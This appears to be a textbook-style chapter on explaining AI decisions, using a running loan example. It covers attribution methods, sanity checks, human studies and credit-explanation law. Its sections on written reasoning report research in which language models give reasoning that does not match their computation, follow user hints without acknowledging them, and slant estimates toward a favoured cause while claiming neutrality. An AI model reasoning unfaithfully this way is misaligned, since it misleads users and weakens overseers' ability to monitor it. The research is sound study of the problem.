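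A low figure does not always mean that the method failed. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", despite containing no reflexive pronoun. Testing this requires removing those sentences too and retraining the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, using about 5,700 GPU hours for the retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the influential sentences its filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Facts are harder to test, because models can partly guess them. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported the facts a model had learned, its accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

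Influence functions connect post-modelling explainability to pre-modelling explainability, because they point to training documents that somebody can inspect, correct or remove. A profile of the five loan records would have flagged the 40 as an outlier before training. But a profile of a billion documents may flag millions of oddities, and influence scores can suggest which of them matter for a particular bad output.

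### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest explanation to obtain is one the language model writes itself. A user can ask for reasons after an answer, and reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. These explanations are usually plausible because the model has learned from human explanations, but they may not be faithful to how the model produced its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match its internal computation. The model correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out that it must end in 5. The two combined to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to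 describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process.

A model's written reasoning can also work backwards from an answer the user suggests. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer. On a square root that the model could calculate, its reasoning reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

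### Hint experiments

Most tests of written reasoning don't look inside the model. They follow four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the lender's language model recommends approval for the applicant who scores 90. When the sentence "The branch manager would refuse this one" is added to the prompt, the model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's income may be unstable. Someone who read only the second reply would have no reason to suspect that the added sentence had influenced it.

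In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), who reports these figures in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate varied with the hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, but had little to do with their size.

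| Hint | Share of changed answers with an acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The higher rates don't prove that models became more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The measured rate also depends on who or what judges the reasoning. Young's second method, which combined keywords with a panel of language models, put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same cases.

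Someone who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that sends applicants only the final answer would usually leave out any acknowledgement of the hint.

Planted hints have become less useful for testing because recent models often ignore them, so Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether a model's own preferences change its answers. They asked models to estimate a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so unbiased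 estimates should fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side in about 90% of cases, and those from GPT-5.6 in 58%.

Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for a result that helped the good cause, while Claude models mostly wrote that they were unbiased. In one example, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, called 48 million its honest answer, and then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models. They could read only summaries of the reasoning for most closed models. They did obtain the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model acknowledged the cause's influence even less often than in the summaries.

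A model can also mention information in its reasoning without disclosing that it acted on that information. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning as disclosure only if it states a decision to tailor the answer. The researchers gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of an apparent tool call, such as an email search. All 15 disclosed the decision less often when the same text came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This is a serious weakness for AI agents, which collect much of their information through tools.

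Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that a model's reasoning may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it does not fully match the internal computation. Experiments by Gema and colleagues support this only weakly. They had a second language model judge whether an answer had followed the user's preferences. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, of which access to the reasoning contributed at most 0.02. For information from tools, the reasoning made no detectable difference. Access to the reasoning helped a weaker judge slightly more.

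### Which approach to use

The three approaches answer different questions and need different access.

| Approach | What it explains | Who can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features and attribution graphs | How the model produced one token of an answer | Researchers and developers with the model's weights | Large initial cost of training the replacement, then expert time for each graph |
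| Influence functions | Which training examples contributed to an output | Developers with the weights and training data, including those who want to repair the data or pay its owners | Gradient calculations for every example considered, and retraining to check the result |
| The model's own account | Which reasons the model puts into words | Anyone who can read the output | Almost nothing to obtain, but many repeated runs to test |

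A lender that rents a language model over the internet has neither the weights nor the training data, so it can use only the explanation the model generates, often in summarised form. The lender can test that explanation cheaply by changing one fact in an application and running the model several times on each version, because the outputs vary. Judging all 10,276 of Young's cases with a commercial language model cost $48.99.

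The lender can also reduce how much it has to explain by using the language model only to extract the three features and calculating the score with the loan formula, as with the scanned bank statements. Staff then only have to check those features against the letter.

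## Testing whether an explanation is correct and useful

Anyone who has the loan formula can check an explanation of it by arithmetic. For a large black box, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so developers must test explanations indirectly. Paterakis and colleagues write that the field still has no standard way to evaluate explainability. Developers use technical tests to look for explanations that do not match the model, change for no good reason or conflict with each other. Only experiments with people can show whether a faithful explanation is useful.

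### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea in two tests of saliency maps, which are heat maps of the attributions for an image's pixels. The first test replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the map at each step with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method fails a test if its maps barely change.

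Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses the gradients at a late layer to find the image regions that matter. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps for random parameters as for trained ones. Its maps had looked convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector produces similar pictures without a trained model.

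After several layers were randomised, the bird in a test photograph was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched those in the original map. A developer should therefore compare the attribution values, including their signs, as well as the pictures.

The lender can run the first test by replacing the numbers in its formula with random ones, for example

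score = 5 + 10·I − 25·S + 15·I·S + 30·D

Measured against the baseline applicant, who has a high income, savings and no loan, the refused applicant's Shapley values change from −40, −30 and −10 to −17.5, +17.5 and +30. A letter template that gives the existing loan as the reason for refusal whenever an applicant has one would not change, so it would fail the test.

An inaccurate explanation can still pass these tests, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the parameter test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and the researchers knew which one determined the label.

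### Removing features and planting a cause

A second test of faithfulness is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and record how quickly the output changes. Suppose the lender starts with the approved applicant, who scores 90, and switches one feature at a time to the refused applicant's values. If the lender switches income, then savings, then existing loan, the score falls to 40, 20 and 10. In the reverse order, it falls to 80, 40 and 10. A ranking passes the test only if the score falls faster than it does in a random order.

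With a complex model, the score may fall only because the partly changed input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a version called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which retrains the model without the features in question and measures the loss of accuracy. But, as with importance measured by retraining, the new model may use home ownership in place of savings and lose no accuracy. The test then wrongly counts against an explanation that correctly named savings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often need explanations of models they cannot access and therefore cannot retrain.

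A developer can also test an explanation method on a case with a known answer. The lender could add a column of random yes-or-no values to a copy of its records, change the repayment labels to match that column, and train a new model. The lender should then flip the column for some applicants and confirm that the predictions flip too. Otherwise it might blame the explanation method for missing something the model never learned. If the method ranks income above the planted column, it has failed. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works on real data, because planted causes are usually simpler and stronger than real patterns.

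### Stability

Some methods use random samples, so two runs for the same applicant can give different explanations. Suppose an analyst estimates the refused applicant's Shapley values from four randomly drawn feature orders. In one run out of 16, every order switches savings before income, and savings wrongly ranks as more important, at −40 against −30 for income. In another four runs out of 16, the two features tie. With 100 orders, the chance of a wrong ranking is below one in a million. An analyst can test a method by repeating it about 20 times with different random seeds and reporting the spread. The method fails if the top feature, a sign or the advice to an applicant changes between runs.

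The other stability test changes the input slightly, for example by adding 100 to an applicant's income. The explanation should hardly change if the prediction hardly changes, but a faithful explanation has to change when the prediction jumps. Applicants who earn 39,900 and 40,100, on either side of the lender's cut-off for a high income, can have scores of 40 and 90. Their SHAP values must differ, because SHAP values add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. Analysts should therefore report how much the prediction changed alongside the change in the explanation. Stability alone does not show that an explanation is correct, since a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

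In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, also gets 1. The researchers revised estimates from ChatGPT in light of the literature to produce these ratings, so they do not replace a measurement on the lender's own model.

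### Agreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. They did not mind different numerical values, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. The simplest of the six measures that the researchers built from these answers is

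feature agreement = (number of features in the top k of both explanations) / k

Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news texts, the methods mostly gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

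Some of the better figures make the methods look better than they are. The defendants' records have seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

In a second study, 25 participants, about half of them from universities, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP most often and gradient times input least often. A third of their reasons were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.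 The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed no principled approach, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

Two conflicting attributions can both be correct if they use different baselines, so an analyst should first check whether the methods measure the same thing. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods work in similar ways. For example, gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed consistently on the defendants' data, but both multiply gradients by input values. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A developer who does this can no longer treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

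### What attributions cannot reveal about complex models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution can be no better than guessing as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

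Three invented models that score applicants by income alone illustrate the problem. The applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 40,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 20 | 50 | +30 | +0.75 |
| B: rises to 80 at 30,000, then falls | 20 | 50 | +30 | −3 |
| C: falls to 35 at 20,000, then rises | 50 | 50 | 0 | +0.75 |

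The attribution is the same for models A and B, but a raise would help the applicant under A and harm them under B. Models A and C give the same score at every income above 20,000, yet income gets 30 points in one and none in the other. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which is far from the applicant, while the applicant is asking about incomes near their own.

The proof extends this to any number of features by constructing models that depend on only one of them. Linearity then reduces the problem to the case in the table, and completeness fixes the attribution. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including bent lines like these. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Under these assumptions,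 any rule for telling two behaviours apart from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of detecting a fall in the score, and specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting a fall when the score rises. The rule does no better than a coin toss by these measures.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training may never produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 cases per network. They tested whether the explanations could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.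 The first question is hard to answer with SHAP values, which compare a case with a baseline and do not measure a slope, but people do use them to decide which features to change.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly, or to gradients when the question concerns a very small change. It also leaves a direct alternative, which is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with a probability of at least

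1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance of finding the change. When ten features may change together, the same method needs roughly 20,000 trials for the chance to exceed 90%.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation of one case can reveal anything about a model's predictions for other cases. They start with all the models that a reader considers possible and that give the known prediction, then keep only those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions than before for some random samples of other cases.

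Suppose the refused applicant knows only that the lender distinguishes eight kinds of applicant. The lender can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible lists of decisions, and 128 of them include this applicant's refusal. If the lender gives the counterfactual explanation that the applicant would have received the loan with a high income and savings, 64 lists remain. If the lender also guarantees that no single change would have been enough, eight remain.

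If income and savings are given as exact amounts, the same counterfactual determines the model's decision at only one point. A random sample of other applicants will almost certainly not include that point, and a flexible enough model could make any decision about them. The main results follow this pattern.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
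|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a fixed limit |
| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a fixed limit, or no closer case has a different decision |

The proofs for the middle column work by changing a model without affecting its predictions for the sample. For gradients, they change the function's slope in a tiny region around the explained case. SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on cases that share at least one exact value with the explained case. A very deep tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values and still fit any predictions for the sample. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them.

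This standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. A reader with good reason to think that wildly bent models are unlikely may learn more than the theorem allows. The standard is also lenient, because it counts an explanation as informative even if it holds only in a tiny region that no real applicant could reach. Günther and colleagues do not call explanations useless. A developer who checks a suspicious attribution by changing the input and running the model is not relying on the attribution alone.

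*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can misrepresent even very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem.

### Experiments with people

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a review finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate their explanations with people. Researchers can test explanations with people by asking participants to predict the model's output, showing them some wrong predictions to see who notices, or measuring the quality of their decisions. Researchers who measure decisions should compare these participants with people who see the model's prediction without an explanation, because the prediction alone often helps.

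Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured the first two abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw a black box. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

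In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked participants to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

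*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined experiments on classification tasks. It found that people did better with explained AI advice than without any help, but the explanations were not the main reason. An expanded analysis from 2026 compared people who received explained advice with unaided people (4,589 participants) and with people who saw AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, and it showed only a small additional gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

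The type of explanation made little difference across these studies, but this evidence is limited. Most research has focused on explanations based on features and has paid less attention to examples, rules and counterfactuals, as Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* points out that researchers also frequently test members of the general public, while many real decisions require experts. A lender should therefore test explanations on its own loan officers, with its own applications.

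### Over-reliance and how to reduce it

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 loan applications correctly. A loan officer who always follows it is right 80 times. One who overrules 10 of its 20 mistakes and 5 of its 80 correct predictions is right 85 times. An explanation improves decisions only if it helps the officer tell the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. If it makes every prediction look more convincing, the officer keeps following the model and is still right only 80 times.

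One remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the design, participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a lender that chose explanations by user satisfaction might choose the wrong ones.

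For an explanation to help, checking the AI's advice must also take less effort than solving the problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 participants look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Higher payment for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

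Explanations in lending rarely make a prediction easy to check, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay. However, a loan officer can check the inputs. If an explanation gives a large weight to a lack of savings, the officer can compare that entry with the application form and may find that the applicant left the field blank.

People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) describes human learning as a promising but understudied way to improve the results people and AI achieve together. Loan officers eventually see which approved borrowers repay, so a lender could test whether this feedback teaches them when to trust the model.

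### Explanation cards

If, as the theoretical results suggest, readers can't draw conclusions from an explanation without knowing how the model behaves around a case, the provider can measure that behaviour and report it. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues propose adding this information to every explanation, with instructions on how to interpret it. The provider, rather than an applicant or a doctor, then has to work out which conclusions are valid.

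Their loan card explains a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a corrected version of a widely used set of loan records.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and advice | The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. The applicant should open a savings account and save 100 marks. |
| Where the advice holds | It holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference. |
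| Warning | Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision. |
| Similar applicants | Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. |

Without the second and third rows, an applicant might take a new job to save faster and then be surprised by another refusal.

A decision tree makes these statements easy to calculate. Each end point of the tree covers a range of values for each feature, and everyone within those ranges gets the same decision. The provider finds the end point that contains the counterfactual and reports its ranges. For the last row, it finds the applicants who are refused at the same end point as this one and would move into the approved ranges with the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative even if the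 model could be any continuous function, and that one without any region is not.

The safe region may not include every approved case, because an applicant who leaves it may reach another end point that also leads to approval. A model that combines many trees has no single end point that defines such a region, so its provider would need another way to find one.

For the refused applicant in the loan example, a card could state that having both a high income and savings leads to approval, with or without an existing loan. It should add that one without the other is not enough, and that the same advice applies to everyone who has neither.

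The medical card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. It gives the patient's score, 0.565, and the rule that positive scores mean "sick". It then describes the region the explanation covers, which is the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. In the example, these are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, cholesterol of 157 to 325 and similar limits for other measurements. For each feature, a fitted line runs through the neighbours' SHAP values, and dotted lines mark the largest and smallest prediction changes the provider measured.

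The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to the prediction only if the dotted lines stay close to the fitted line. For the same model, a combination of 100 small trees, the dotted lines were close to the fitted line for one patient and far from it for another. A provider therefore has to check SHAP plots for each patient and can't approve them once for the whole model.

The card supports conclusions only about the model, not about whether ageing causes heart disease or whether the prediction is correct. Its dotted lines are also less certain than the ranges on the loan card, because they come from 50 patients, and a new patient in the same region could fall outside them.

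Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work. Such tests matter because a card gives people more to read, and in the apartment experiments extra information made participants worse at noticing mistakes. A lender could give some applicants the plain counterfactual and others the card, then ask both groups whether the advice would still hold after a change of job.

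## Giving people the explanations the law requires

The applicant who scored 10 may have a legal right to know why. Three overlapping EU laws include such a right, and which applies depends on the type of loan, the date and whether a person took part in the decision. US and Canadian lenders have different duties, so a letter that satisfies one law may not satisfy another.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

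The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions in some cases, for example if they are necessary for a contract, but the person can ask for human review, express a view and contest the result. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

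In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The agency then owes the applicant the information. Without this ruling, the lender might say that the agency did the calculation, while the agency might say that it only supplied a number.

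National courts disagreed about how detailed this information had to be. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights of the factors across all decisions. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted both those weights and the reasons for the individual result. Under the Amsterdam approach, the lender could tell the refused applicant that income generally counts for more than savings, and savings for more than an existing loan, without saying which of these had led to the refusal.

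### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice dealt with this question in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least sufficient reasons why it could not. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to do to comply, so it asked the Court of Justice.

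The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22 followed on 27 February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not make it compulsory.

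The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is only plausible. If the lender blamed the existing loan for the refusal, it would not be describing the procedure it used, even if the reason sounded sensible.

Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough either, because the Court does not regard it as a concise and intelligible explanation. To understand even the short loan formula, most applicants would need to know what I, S and D stand for, what income counts as high and which score leads to approval.

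If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk. For the loan model, the lender could give the applicant the counterfactual and show the full formula only to the authority.

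### The consumer credit directive

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made without real human involvement. A lender whose staff make the final decision may therefore fall outside it, even if they almost always follow the score. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers more cases, because it applies whenever assessing a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. EU countries have had to apply national laws based on the directive since 20 November 2026.

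The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not home mortgages.

Górski points out that the directive leaves open the meaning of "logic", which could be anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description of how the model transformed the data. He treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting the directive because their wording is similar. By that reasoning, the Dun & Bradstreet standard is probably the best available guide to what a lender must now tell a consumer, although the Court was not interpreting the directive.

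Article 18(3) allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender that uses an unusual feature, such as the time of day someone applies, would struggle to comply even if it explained the feature perfectly.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work, so a lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

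Article 10 requires providers to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and to examine it for bias. This examination should find faults like the lender's savings field, which was blank for 30% of group B and stored as "no savings". Article 11 requires technical documentation, including datasheets on the training data and the reasons for the main design choices. These documents should include the reason for the threshold of 60.

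Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use the system. As Günther and colleagues explain, Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to give deployers the information they need to interpret an output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any capabilities of the system that are relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to disregard or override its output. A loan officer who sees only "10, refused" has little basis for deciding whether to override the refusal.

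None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The others were still under development.

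Article 86 gives affected people the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

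Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general start date, because the 2026 amendment did not change it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. But it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and the amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already in use before then from the whole act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a lender that already uses its model owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 for now. The argument against this reading is that Article 86 would then have no effect for its first 16 months.

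For consumer loans, the uncertainty may not matter. Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that the article does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the credit directive already gives applicants an explanation. This is convincing for loans the directive covers, but less so for credit scoring as a whole. A mortgage applicant may have neither the directive's right nor the GDPR's if a person at the bank makes the final decision. Article 86 could still help that applicant, and job candidates whom an employer rejects using a CV-ranking system.

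The AI Act also probably does not cover the loan formula if a manager made up its numbers by hand, because the act excludes rules defined solely by people. The GDPR and the credit directive would still apply, because they depend on automated processing, whether or not it uses machine learning.

The 2026 amendment also helps lenders look for bias. Providers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation has to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed them. This permission is in the new Article 4a and already applies, so a lender can start using such data more than a year before its duties under Article 10 begin.

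### Specific reasons in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the principal reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards.

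A lender that selects reasons from a credit score has to choose a baseline for comparison, as with Shapley values. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or slightly above the minimum for approval, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

For the refused applicant, both comparisons put income first and savings second. The existing loan has no effect in the first comparison, because the lowest-scoring approved applicants have one too, but it ranks third in the second comparison. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The first comparison is safer for this model, because a lender that used the second and automatically listed up to four factors would include the existing loan, which never changes a decision.

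The commentary also requires the stated reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. US law therefore requires accurate reasons but less detail about the procedure than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view that lenders cannot use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse a missing or vague reason. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the nearest item from a sample list if that item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau can withdraw these circulars without changing the law because they are guidance, so lenders should check their current status before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute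 and Regulation B, neither of which exempts black-box models.

### Canada: separate duties to customers and supervisors

Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. On request, the business must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters behind the decision. The person can also present their case to an employee who can review the decision. These requirements are close to the European rules for automated decisions, but the Quebec law explicitly includes "reasons".

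Canadian banks also have duties to their federal supervisor, OSFI. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, sets out how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models. A bank will have to show OSFI how it develops, checks and monitors a model. The guideline does not give customers a right to an explanation, so the documentation a bank prepares under E-23 would not replace a letter to a refused applicant.

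### Which stage serves which duty

A lender can prepare for several of these duties at once if it keeps the right information at each stage of development.

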